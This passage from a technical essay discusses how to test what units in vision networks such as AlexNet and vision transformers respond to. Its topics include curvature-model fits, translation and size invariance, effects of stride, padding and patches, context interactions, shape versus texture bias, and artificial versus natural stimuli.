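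AlexNet has over 1.5 million units, but most are copies of the same filters at different positions. Pospisil and colleagues therefore recorded only the central copy of each filter in the five convolutional layers (Conv1 to Conv5). They also recorded every unit in the three fully connected layers (FC6 to FC8), where each unit receives input from the whole previous layer, for a total of 22,096 units.

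They then tried to explain each unit's responses with the angular position and curvature model, which physiologists had developed for V4. The model describes a shape by points along its outline. Point $j$ of shape $i$ has a curvature $c_{i,j}$, from −1 for a sharp notch to +1 for a sharp point, and an angular position $a_{i,j}$, its direction from the centre of the shape. The predicted response is

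$$R_i = k\,\max_j\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_{i,j}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a_{i,j}-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\right].$$

This is the product of two Gaussian tuning curves, one centred on a preferred curvature $\mu_c$ and one on a preferred direction $\mu_a$. Because the model takes the maximum, only the best-matching piece of outline determines its response. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, criticise this restriction. They found that V4 cells combine several parts of a shape, some of which lower the response.

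For each unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values of each of the four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the responses. They left out units that responded much more or less sparsely than V4 neurons do. Of all units, 13% did not respond to any shape. From Conv2 onwards, the typical fit was slightly better than for 109 V4 neurons, but worse after the V4 data were corrected for noise.

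The model had so many combinations to choose from that it might have fitted almost any set of responses. To check, they shuffled each unit's responses among the 362 shapes and fitted the model again. The correlation was above 0.07 for 99% of units with the real responses and below 0.07 for 99% of units with the shuffled ones. They also tested an untrained copy of AlexNet with random weights. Only about 14% of its units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the highest values in the trained network.

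These controls show that the fits reflect a real effect of training. They don't rule out the possibility that a unit is responding to a slanted line at one spot, because a trained unit that does so also ranks centred shapes consistently, and shuffling would destroy that ranking.

### Unit Conv2-113

Unit 113 in the second convolutional layer is an example of the problem. When the shapes were centred, the correlation between its responses and the model's predictions was 0.78 (the paper's list of example units gives 0.76). The fitted parameters described a sharp point at the upper left, and the eight shapes that excited the unit most all had one.

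Pospisil and colleagues then moved the shapes sideways in steps of 2 pixels and measured response strength at each position as the square root of the sum of squared responses to all the shapes. At 13 pixels left of centre, the strength was still 87% of its maximum, but the unit preferred different shapes, as its responses to the individual shapes had almost no correlation with those at the centre.

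Photographs suggested why the unit's preference changed. Those that excited it most contained lines at a particular orientation, and texture running roughly at right angles to those lines suppressed it. The shapes it had preferred at the centre all had long edges leading up to the point, so "responds to lines at this orientation" is a better explanation than "responds to a point at the upper left", even though the curvature model fitted the centred shapes well.

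The sizes of AlexNet's filters imply that a Conv2 unit has a receptive field 51 pixels wide. At 13 pixels from the centre, the largest shapes extended 3 or 4 pixels past its edge. This probably explains little of the change, since most of the shapes were smaller.

### Measuring translation invariance

A unit is translation invariant if its preferences stay the same when the stimulus moves, even if the strength of its response changes. In the invented example below, units A and B respond identically at the centre, so a researcher who tested only there would describe them the same way.

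| Shape | A, centre | A, left | B, centre | B, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point at upper left | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Point at top | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Rounded top | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Notch at top | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Unit A responds equally strongly in both places, but the correlation between its two columns is zero. Unit B's responses halve on the left, but the correlation is 1, so Unit B is the invariant one. Response strength alone would suggest that Unit A is.

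Averaging over positions can hide the problem. Unit A's averages are 9, 4, 6 and 1, which makes the rounded top its second choice, though at the centre it hardly responds to that shape. A common remedy is to split each activation into parts:

$$a_{ij} = m + s_i + p_j + e_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $s_i$ the effect of shape $i$, $p_j$ the effect of position $j$, and $e_{ij}$ the interaction, which is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained. For unit A, shape and interaction each account for half of the variation and position for none. But unit B also has an interaction, worth about 9% of its variation, because halving the responses halves the differences between shapes. An interaction alone therefore doesn't show that a preference has changed.

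Pospisil and colleagues use an index that ignores such changes in strength. If $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position $i$, then

$$\mathrm{TI} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}_j)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{SD}(\mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(\mathbf{p}_j)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the correlations between positions, which gives little weight to positions where the unit responds almost equally to all the shapes. The index is 0 for unit A and 1 for unit B.

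Conv2-113 has an invariance index of 0.70, which seems high for a unit whose preferences change completely within 13 pixels. The index covers only positions where every shape fits inside the receptive field, which in this layer are those within about 10 pixels of the centre. Many of the pairs of positions it compares are also only a few pixels apart. An invariance index is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of positions it covers.

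The index rose clearly with depth. Only the last four layers, Conv5 to FC8, had medians close to or above the median for 39 V4 neurons. Unit FC7-3591, which resembled a V4 neuron more closely than any other unit, scored about 0.9. The rise is more impressive because deeper units have larger receptive fields, so their scores cover a wider range of positions.

This required learned weights as well as AlexNet's convolutional design, which applies the same filters everywhere and pools the results over small areas. In the untrained network, which has the same design, fully connected units rarely reached the median of the trained ones.

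The deep units were more invariant, but the shapes excited them less relative to photographs. For the ten most V4-like units in each layer, Pospisil and colleagues divided the highest response to any of 50,000 photographs by the highest response to any shape. The ratio averaged about 2 in Conv2 to Conv4, 4 to 5 in FC6 and FC7, and more than 8 in FC8. The comparison favours photographs because there were far more of them than shapes. Still, the result fits the researchers' view that several properties excite the deep units, including outline, texture and colour.

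### Stride and padding in convolutional networks

In an ideal convolutional layer, moving the image moves the whole pattern of activations by the same amount, a property called equivariance. A unit at a fixed position can still lose its response when the stimulus moves, while a neighbouring copy of the same filter gains it. A filter can therefore look sensitive to position if a researcher records only one copy, but not if they record the maximum over all copies.

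Most networks break equivariance by skipping positions. A layer with stride $s$ applies its filter only at every $s$th position:

$$y[n] = \sum_k w[k]\,x[sn+k]$$

In a layer with a stride of $s$ pixels, moving the input by $s$ pixels moves the output by exactly one place. If the input moves by less, the filter lands on different parts of the pattern, and the output may change altogether. Strides multiply from layer to layer. AlexNet's first filters have a stride of 4 and the pooling after them has a stride of 2, so Conv2 units are 8 pixels apart. When Pospisil and colleagues plotted the average correlation in Conv4 against distance, the curve had small fluctuations that repeated every 8 pixels. An experimenter who moved the shapes in steps of 8 pixels would have missed them.

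Such effects can also change a network's output. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that moving an image by one pixel could change a network's answer up to 30% of the time. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested newer models by moving the frame of a photograph one pixel, which removes one column of pixels and adds another. They then checked whether the shift changed which of 1,300 images from the same class was closest in the model's internal representation. A random one-pixel shift changed the closest image 24% of the time for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 15% of the time for DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. For 38% of photographs, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed DINOv2's closest image.

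Near-ties may explain part of this, since a tiny change can swap two images that are almost equally close. The predicted class changed much less often, in 5.5% of cases for ResNet50 and 2.4% for DINOv2.

Shifman and Weiss also tested a network that was fully robust by design to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Ordinary one-pixel shifts could still change the closest image for about one photograph in ten, because they bring in new content. Designed stimuli avoid this problem when a small shape moves across a plain background without touching the edge of the image, because cyclic and ordinary shifts then produce the same picture.

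Image borders also cause position effects. A filter that overlaps the edge needs values for pixels that don't exist, and most networks fill them in with zeros. This padding lets units detect how close the border is. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that zeros give a network more information about position than repeating, mirroring or wrapping the image does. According to *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022), training greatly strengthens the pattern that padding leaves in the activations.

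*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) tested whether networks use information about position. The networks had to tell in which order two coloured squares appeared on a black background, but in the training images one order always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. Some networks could use location instead of order, but those with enough padding for every filter weight to reach every pixel did not, and they did best when the squares moved. However, *Unveiling The Mask* points out that black has the same value as the padding, and it found that even these networks were no longer translation invariant when the background colour changed. A position test should therefore use more than one background brightness.

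Good performance near the border doesn't show that units behave normally there. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) trained networks to sharpen images with several padding methods. Zeros were an unusually poor estimate of the missing pixels, but the networks learned to compensate, and their errors near the edge were about the same size with all of the methods.

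Padding can't explain the result for Conv2-113. Even in Conv5, the central units have receptive fields 163 pixels wide, which leaves 32 pixels of image on each side.

### Patches and position codes in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, then turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) identifies the patches and the position codes as the parts that break equivariance. Cutting an image into 16-pixel patches is the same as applying filters with a stride of 16. A small shape can fall within one patch or across four, depending on its position.

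In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how dividing an image into patches affects fine detail. They drew grids of coloured cells in 512-by-512-pixel images and trained a small network to read the colours from the internal values of two vision transformers with 16-pixel patches. Accuracy generally fell as the cells shrank, but it peaked at 32 and 48 cells per side, where the cells line up regularly with the patches. Accuracy was lower for grids with cells of nearly the same size, so size alone can't explain the peaks. Accuracy was also low at some places in the image, whatever the size of the grid.

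Text shows the same effect. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) moved pages of text in steps of 2 pixels across the width of a patch. Some offsets restored the model's performance on moderately dense pages that it had read badly. The offset hardly mattered on pages with less text.

Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, treats the offset of the patch grid as a nuisance variable. For a patch of width $P$, the method runs the network at offsets of 0 and $P/2$ in each direction, which makes four runs, and lines the outputs up again. The instability at pixel $p$ is

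$$\sigma^2(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|F_k(p)-\bar F(p)\big\|^2,$$

where $F_k(p)$ is the list of activations at that pixel in run $k$, $\bar F(p)$ is their average, and $K$ is 4. For a single unit, this is just the variance of its activation. It is most useful next to the variance between shapes, because if the two are similar, the unit's preference may depend on how the patches cut up the drawing.

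Averaging the four outputs improved accuracy in all eight of Ercan's main comparisons. When DINOv2 matched points between images, its accuracy rose from 24.4% to 28.2%. Most of the other gains were around one percentage point, so the offset usually has a modest effect on final predictions. The effect could be larger for single units, whose differences partly cancel in the output.

Position codes can make a unit's activation depend on location regardless of what the image shows. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) used linear regression to predict each patch's coordinates from its activations. The images were microscope pictures of materials with no preferred direction, so their content gave little information about position. The regression's $R^2$ was 0.97 for DINOv3, 0.86 for the small version of DINOv2, and only 0.12 for CLIP, which was trained on captioned images.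 A few channels in the DINO models rose or fell steadily across the image, whatever its content.

If a researcher moves a shape across the image and always records the patch underneath it, a channel whose baseline activation is higher on one side will appear to prefer shapes on that side. Subtracting the same patches' activations on a blank background removes this offset, but not an interaction in which position changes how strongly the channel responds to the shape.

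Designers can reduce these effects, but a researcher studying an existing network has to measure them. Pawlowsky and colleagues retrained DINOv2 with a position code based only on distances between patches, and the activations no longer predicted position. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a vision transformer whose answers stayed the same in about 99% of tests with cyclic shifts, including shifts by fractions of a pixel.

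### What changes when a stimulus gets larger

Enlarging a drawing changes several properties at once. If the researcher multiplies all its dimensions by $m$:

| Property | New value | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial frequency (stripes per pixel) | divided by $m$ | Redraw the stripes at their original spacing |
| Line width | multiplied by $m$ | Redraw the lines at their original width |
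| Curvature in pixels | divided by $m$ | Compare arcs of equal radius and different length |
| Area within the receptive field | multiplied by $m^2$, until the shape overfills it | Compare filled shapes with outlines |
| Distance of each edge from the centre | multiplied by $m$ | Move the shape so that the important edge stays put |

Enlarging a stimulus can drastically change the input to a unit. A 32-pixel white circle fits within the 51-pixel field of a Conv2 unit. At 64 pixels, the circle covers the whole field except for slivers at the corners, so the unit receives an almost uniformly white square. If the unit stops responding, we can't infer from this whether it prefers small circles.

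Changes in curvature are harder to deal with because curvature can be measured in pixels or relative to the whole shape. As an arc grows, its curvature in pixels falls, but its relative curvature stays the same. *Dissociable Perceptual Effects of Visual Adaptation* separates the two in experiments on people by changing the size of a curve while keeping its proportions. The AlexNet experiment used a single size for its main measurements, so they can't show which kind of curvature a unit responds to. The curve detectors in GoogLeNet respond over a wide range of radii, but their orientation tuning changes with the radius.

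### Crossing position, size and frequency

In a crossed design, the researcher combines every value of one property with every value of another. For size and spatial frequency, the stimuli could be striped discs of diameter $D$, with stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ pixels. Each disc then contains $D/\lambda$ repeats. A unit that follows frequency in the image should prefer the same $\lambda$ at every size, while one that follows the pattern relative to the object should prefer the same number of repeats:

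| Disc diameter | Best $\lambda$ if the image matters | Best $\lambda$ if the object matters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 8 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 32 pixels | 8 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 64 pixels | 8 pixels | 16 pixels |

The two explanations predict the same response at 32 pixels, so testing only at that size couldn't separate them. Lim, Inagaki and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of convolutional neural networks reveals the computational properties*, made this distinction for small networks that classify facial expressions. A large group of units near the output followed frequency in the image, and others followed frequency relative to the face.

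Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, presented six shapes at three sizes to AlexNet and another classifier, VGG-16. Many units were size-tolerant in the sense that they ranked the shapes similarly at every size, but few had the same preferred size for all six shapes. For most units, a description such as "prefers small stimuli" would therefore hold for only some shapes.

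A unit that tolerates changes in a stimulus's position may not tolerate changes in its size, and vice versa. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes two units in the same layer of the classifier VGG-19. One responded to a grid pattern wherever its lines fell, as long as they were spaced correctly. The other responded to circles of various sizes, but only in the lower half of its receptive field.

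A crossed test of Conv2-113 could use three outlines: a sharp corner pointing to the upper left, the same corner rounded off, and one side of the corner alone. The researcher could draw each at 16, 24 and 32 pixels, with thin and thick lines, at 25 positions on a grid. Steps of 5 pixels would keep even the largest drawings inside the receptive field and give the five positions in each direction different offsets relative to the 8-pixel stride. This makes 450 images, which a computer can process in seconds. If the unit detects points, the sharp corner should excite it most at nearly every position and size. If it detects lines, the single side should excite it about as much as the whole corner whenever that side lies in the right place, and enlarging the corner should change the response mainly by moving that side.

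## Context: when something else in the image drives the response

Photographs of boats nearly always show water, so a unit that activates strongly on them may be responding only to the water. In that case, it is wrong to say the unit detects boats. The unit may instead respond to boats, but more strongly when there is water around them. It may also respond only when a boat and water appear together.

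To find out, an experimenter needs the boat alone, the water alone, the boat on the water, and the same two pieces rearranged, for instance with the water above the boat. An empty background gives the baseline. In an invented example, the activations might be:

| What the unit responds to | Neither | Boat alone | Water alone | Both | Both, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
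| Boats, more strongly with water | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 to 8 |
| A boat on top of water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Ordinary photographs fill in only the "both" column, where the three units look identical. The last column shows whether the arrangement matters, because a unit that needed a boat and water anywhere in the image would still reach 8 there.

### Calculating an interaction

The first four columns form a two-by-two table. For the unit that responds to boats more strongly with water, it looks like this:

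| | No water | Water |
|---|---|---|
| **No boat** | 0 | 0 |
| **Boat** | 4 | 8 |

Adding a boat raises the activation by 4 without water and by 8 with it. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

$$I = (a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{water}}) - (a_{\text{boat}} - a_{\text{neither}}) = (8-0)-(4-0) = 4$$

The interaction is 0 for the unit that responds to water and 8 for the unit that needs the combination. It is also 0 for a unit that adds 4 for a boat and 4 for water, so the researcher also has to look at the separate cells.

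Rectification can create an interaction. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is −5 when the image contains neither a boat nor water, and each of them adds 4. The sums for neither, boat alone, water alone and both are −5, −1, −1 and 3, so the interaction is 0. After rectification they become 0, 0, 0 and 3, the pattern of a unit that responds only when both are present. This is another reason to record activations before rectification.

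Making the "water alone" image can also be hard. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that image models may infer an object from its context and represent it even after someone has erased its pixels. If the experimenter erases a boat from a photograph of a harbour, a unit that really does respond to boats might stay active. A photograph of open sea would be a better test because it implies a boat less strongly.

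### Faces, bodies and surrounding stripes

Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) used a similar design on monkeys in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*. They recorded from areas of the visual cortex where cells respond much more to faces than to bodies or objects. In some photographs, they placed the same non-face object twice, once directly above a body and once elsewhere. In the more face-selective area, the cells responded more to the copy above the body.

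A body also raised the response to face-shaped patches of noise and to outlines of faces, but it did not change the response to real faces. Arcaro and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which a clear face already excites the cells so strongly that a body can add nothing. An experiment that used only clear faces would have found no effect of context, so it helps to include weak or ambiguous versions of the part under test.

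The surroundings alone could excite these cells, which responded to the empty space above a headless body. When the experimenters rotated the body, the response was strongest when the missing head would have fallen in the receptive field. Feet in the receptive field also produced some response, so an expected face may not fully explain the results. The same cells had responded only weakly to bodies shown at the centre of the receptive field, where experimenters usually put them.

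In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) tested whether cells need a combination of parts. They made 100 faces by combining the eyes of ten monkeys with the mouths of ten monkeys, and did the same with inner and outer faces, heads and bodies, and monkeys and scenes. For one cell, the choice of eyes explained 38% of the variation in its responses, the choice of mouth 2%, and the interaction between them at most 2%. The responses of most of the 208 face-selective cells also depended mainly on a single part. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports a similar result for objects that look like faces to people.

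A cell can show a small interaction in this design and still need the rest of the face. Every combined face had a mouth, so a cell that needed a mouth but responded equally whichever monkey it came from would show no interaction. Waidmann and colleagues also showed the parts by themselves, and some cells responded more to the isolated part, others to the combined image.

In convolutional networks, what surrounds a stimulus often lowers a unit's response to it. In *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023) found the striped pattern that best excited each unit in AlexNet and VGG-16. They enlarged it until the response reached 95% of its peak, and treated that area as the centre. Then they rotated stripes shown only in the centre, only in the surrounding ring, and in the ring while the centre kept its best pattern.

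On average, the ring lowered the response most when its stripes had the same orientation as those in the centre, a relationship that was absent in an untrained network. A unit that responds strongly to a small striped patch may therefore respond weakly when the same stripes fill the image. The ring alone had little effect on most units, but some responded to it, so calling it context is misleading for those units.

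### Active patches and their causes in vision transformers

A convolutional unit's small receptive field limits where the cause of its response can be, at least in the earlier layers. In a vision transformer, each attention layer mixes information across the whole image. In simplified form, it updates the activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ at patch $i$ by

$$\mathbf{h}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,V\mathbf{h}_j,$$

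where $V$ is a learned matrix and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the contents of the patches and add up to 1. After one such layer, the activations at any patch can depend on every other patch. A feature may be active on a patch of floor because of something on the other side of the picture.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tried to trace such activations back to their causes. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer. For a feature active at a given patch, they calculated how much each input patch contributed to the activation. Their preferred method, AttnLRP, divides the activation among the values that produced it, layer by layer, back to the image. They call this map of contributions the effective receptive field.

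Han and colleagues named one feature "Despair". It was most active on a patch of background floor, but the map highlighted spilled pills, and they report that the feature fires only when pills appear with a frowning face. They describe another feature, which might be mistaken for an open-mouth detector, as a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose together.

They tested the maps by inserting patches from the photograph into a blank image, the most important first. If a map is right, the feature's activation should return quickly. Across the layers, it returned much faster when patches were ranked by the maps than when they were ranked by the feature's own activation at each patch. AttnLRP also did better than three other ways of calculating the maps. The advantage was modest for features that were active on or near their causes.

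Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features whose most active patches didn't match their causes were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. With only 100 features, sampling error alone gives that figure a range of roughly 8% to 22%. The first 100 may also be atypical, because the study used Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features and tend to put the most general ones first.

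These tests are good evidence that a feature's location can mislead, but weaker evidence that a feature needs a conjunction of parts. Suppose the roaring-face feature has an activation of 8. A map could credit 4 to the eyes and 4 to the nose whether their effects add up or each has no effect without the other. Inserting the eyes alone would distinguish these cases, giving an activation of 4 if the effects add up and 0 if the feature needs both parts. The full test would also include the nose alone and both parts rearranged, each with and without the open mouth.

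In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measure dependence on context without calculating contributions. They cut two overlapping crops from a photograph, offset by exactly one patch horizontally and vertically. In CLIP ViT-L/14, 225 of the 256 patches in each crop also appear in the other, with identical pixels but different positions and slightly different surroundings. A feature that responds to the content of a patch should stay active when that content appears in the other crop.

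Ro and colleagues measure the average distance that the activation has to move to turn one crop's map into the other's, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid. If all the activation moved five patches sideways, this value would be $5/(15\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.24$. A feature's score is the average of this value over five images that strongly activate the feature. In this model, 4,881 of 32,768 features (15%) scored above the cutoff of 0.20. In two other versions of CLIP, 29% and 32% of features scored above lower cutoffs, which Ro and colleagues chose from each model's distribution of scores.

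The high-scoring features were active mostly on outlier tokens, which are patches with unusually large activations. These patches often lie in plain background and seem to collect information about the whole image, which could explain why "Despair" appeared on the floor. However, the score measures only how unstable a feature's location is, not the cause, and shifting the crop changes the position codes as well as the context.

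### Shape against texture

Two cues can also be hard to separate because they belong to the same object, like a cat's outline and its fur. Researchers can make conflict stimuli, in which the two cues point to different answers, instead of masking one cue.

The best-known ones, such as the cat with an elephant's skin, come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures. People and four convolutional networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

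When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other networks. Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the answer. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%.

Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks rely on texture, but a forced choice between two cues doesn't measure reliance on either. Take two invented networks and the score each gives to the correct animal:

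| | Neither cue | Shape only | Texture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Network B | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Both networks give a cat with elephant skin 5 for "cat" and 6 for "elephant", so both classify it by texture every time. But removing the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat lowers network A's score from 11 to 5 and network B's only from 6 to 5. Network B hardly relies on texture, because shape alone gives nearly the full score. The conflict experiment covers only the two middle columns, but reliance on texture also depends on the last column.

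Reporting the result as a share also hides how often the network names either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same share as one that scores 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could answer with any class they knew, they named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. Most of their answers matched neither, so the share would exclude them.

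Kim and colleagues therefore built cleaner images of shapes and textures and scored the two separately. The score is the average of $1/r_i$, where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class in the network's list of answers for image $i$. Networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to an image had looked strongly biased towards shape on the conflict images. On the new images, this training did not increase their sensitivity to either cue. These scores measure how well a network recognises each cue by itself, but the network may not use that cue when both are present.

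### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to the conflict images too. The textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, support the point about the background. Removing the texture around the object substantially raised measured shape bias across 86 models, although the shapes were the same.

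Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while preserving edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

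| Share of accuracy kept | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training reduced this reliance considerably with the same architecture. This fits *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which, as they summarise it, traced texture bias mainly to training methods.

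The 28% and 80% for the basic ResNet-50 aren't directly comparable, though, because the treatments differed in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy much more. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet. Comparisons within a column are safer because the treatment is the same throughout.

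In further tests, Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, leaving only shape, texture or colour. Accuracy was highest with shape, lower with texture and very low with colour. This supports their conclusion, but the images meant to preserve only shape probably still contained a lot of texture. The results also depend on the kind of image. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy when texture was missing, and most of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

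Doshi and colleagues found a way to rearrange the pieces of an image and still show an intact object. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, the chance of guessing both is $1/81$, or about 1.2%.

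A vision transformer trained on labelled images got 24% of the pairs right, while a similar one trained on captioned images, SigLIP, got 78%. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost the same, at 76% and 75%. Training on repainted photographs greatly increased the share of shape answers on conflict images but had little or no effect on the score on the pairs. The increase in shape answers may therefore have come largely from weaker responses to texture.

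The new arrangement also creates new edges, but these don't seem to be enough to identify the correct answer. BagNets, convolutional networks that can use only small areas of an image, scored close to chance. The transformer DINOv2 scored much lower when Doshi and colleagues limited attention in a middle layer to patches one or two steps away. Blocking attention to those nearby patches instead made little difference, so the network needed information from distant parts of the image.

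These pairs would also help test single units. If a unit responds to fur anywhere in the image, its average activation should be about the same for both arrangements, whereas a unit that responds to an elephant's outline should activate much more for one than the other.

How a network represents texture is a separate question from how much it uses texture to name objects. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) compared photographs of textures with versions made by three algorithms, which preserve different amounts of the original structure. They showed 51 people three images for a fifth of a second and asked which was of a different type. They also measured how similarly networks represented each pair of types, by checking whether images that were close neighbours in one type had counterparts that were close neighbours in the other.

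Three transformers had similar representations for the types of texture that people confused. The convolutional network VGG-19 showed no significant relationship with people's answers, but it was the only convolutional network in the study, and each correlation had only six data points, one for each pair of the four texture types. De Paolis and colleagues also averaged the transformers' activations across the image. If VGG-19's activations kept information about position, the comparison would have put it at a disadvantage, because the algorithms can move parts of a texture around. Even a network that matched people perfectly on this test might make little use of texture when it identifies a cat.

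## Artificial and natural stimuli: whether results on simple inputs carry over

Researchers can easily control drawn arcs, striped discs and white noise, but photographs rarely contain anything like them. *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* (Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch, 2022) points out that laboratory studies of the eye have long relied on the assumption that findings from such simple stimuli carry over to natural scenes. Most tests of network units with designed stimuli rely on it too.

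### The dispute in vision science

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing articles on the use of natural stimuli in vision research. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) argued that the goal is to understand how the brain processes what an animal encounters, which requires knowing the characteristics of natural stimuli and how neurons respond to them. Most ideas about sensory processing had come from simple stimuli with a few adjustable parameters, but they considered natural stimuli vital for further progress.

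Rust and Movshon (*In praise of artifice*, 2005) argued that researchers should build models with artificial stimuli and use natural ones only to test them. They agreed that a good model must predict responses to any stimulus, including natural scenes. Their main objection to building models with natural images was that the properties of these images occur together in complex and poorly understood ways. If a neuron fires when a photograph contains a slanted edge, the cause could be the edge or something that usually accompanies it. To correct for this, a researcher has to assume what kind of computation the neuron performs, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

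They also argued from the history of the standard model of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), which originally had one or two filters. By 2005, researchers had added several features, all discovered with artificial stimuli, including more filters, mechanisms that adjust the cell's sensitivity to brightness and contrast, and suppression by the surroundings. The old model may fail on natural scenes because it lacks these features. If a model with all of them also failed, researchers would need artificial stimuli again to find out what was missing.

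An experiment on cats supports the other side. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, first worked out which striped pattern each V1 cell preferred. For every natural image, they then made a noise image with the same overall contrast and the same amount $x$ of the preferred pattern. They fitted

$$r = r_0 + \beta x^2$$

to the responses to each set of images. If only the preferred pattern mattered, $\beta$ would be the same for both sets. It was higher for natural images in complex cells, which respond to their pattern whether it is light on dark or dark on light. In 14 simple cells, which do distinguish the two, there was no significant difference. Felsen and colleagues traced the effect to the way edges and lines make the waves in a natural image line up. They got the same result in ten more complex cells when they measured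 the preferred pattern with gratings, so it doesn't depend on having used natural images for that step.

Measuring these complex cells only with noise would therefore underestimate their sensitivity in natural scenes. But Felsen and colleagues needed carefully matched artificial images to discover this, so their experiment also illustrates the method Rust and Movshon recommend.

Later work has found further uses for artificial stimuli. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (2019) used them to expose faults in models fitted to databases of natural images. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (2026), white noise revealed the scale at which cells in the eye combine fine detail. A natural movie did not, because natural scenes contain so little fine detail that smoothing it away hardly changed the movie.

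Rust and Movshon concede that natural images may be the only way to begin studying neurons in higher visual areas, whose circuitry is unknown. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, adds that noise is of little use in these areas because it almost never contains anything that excites a highly selective neuron.

### What the arguments imply for networks

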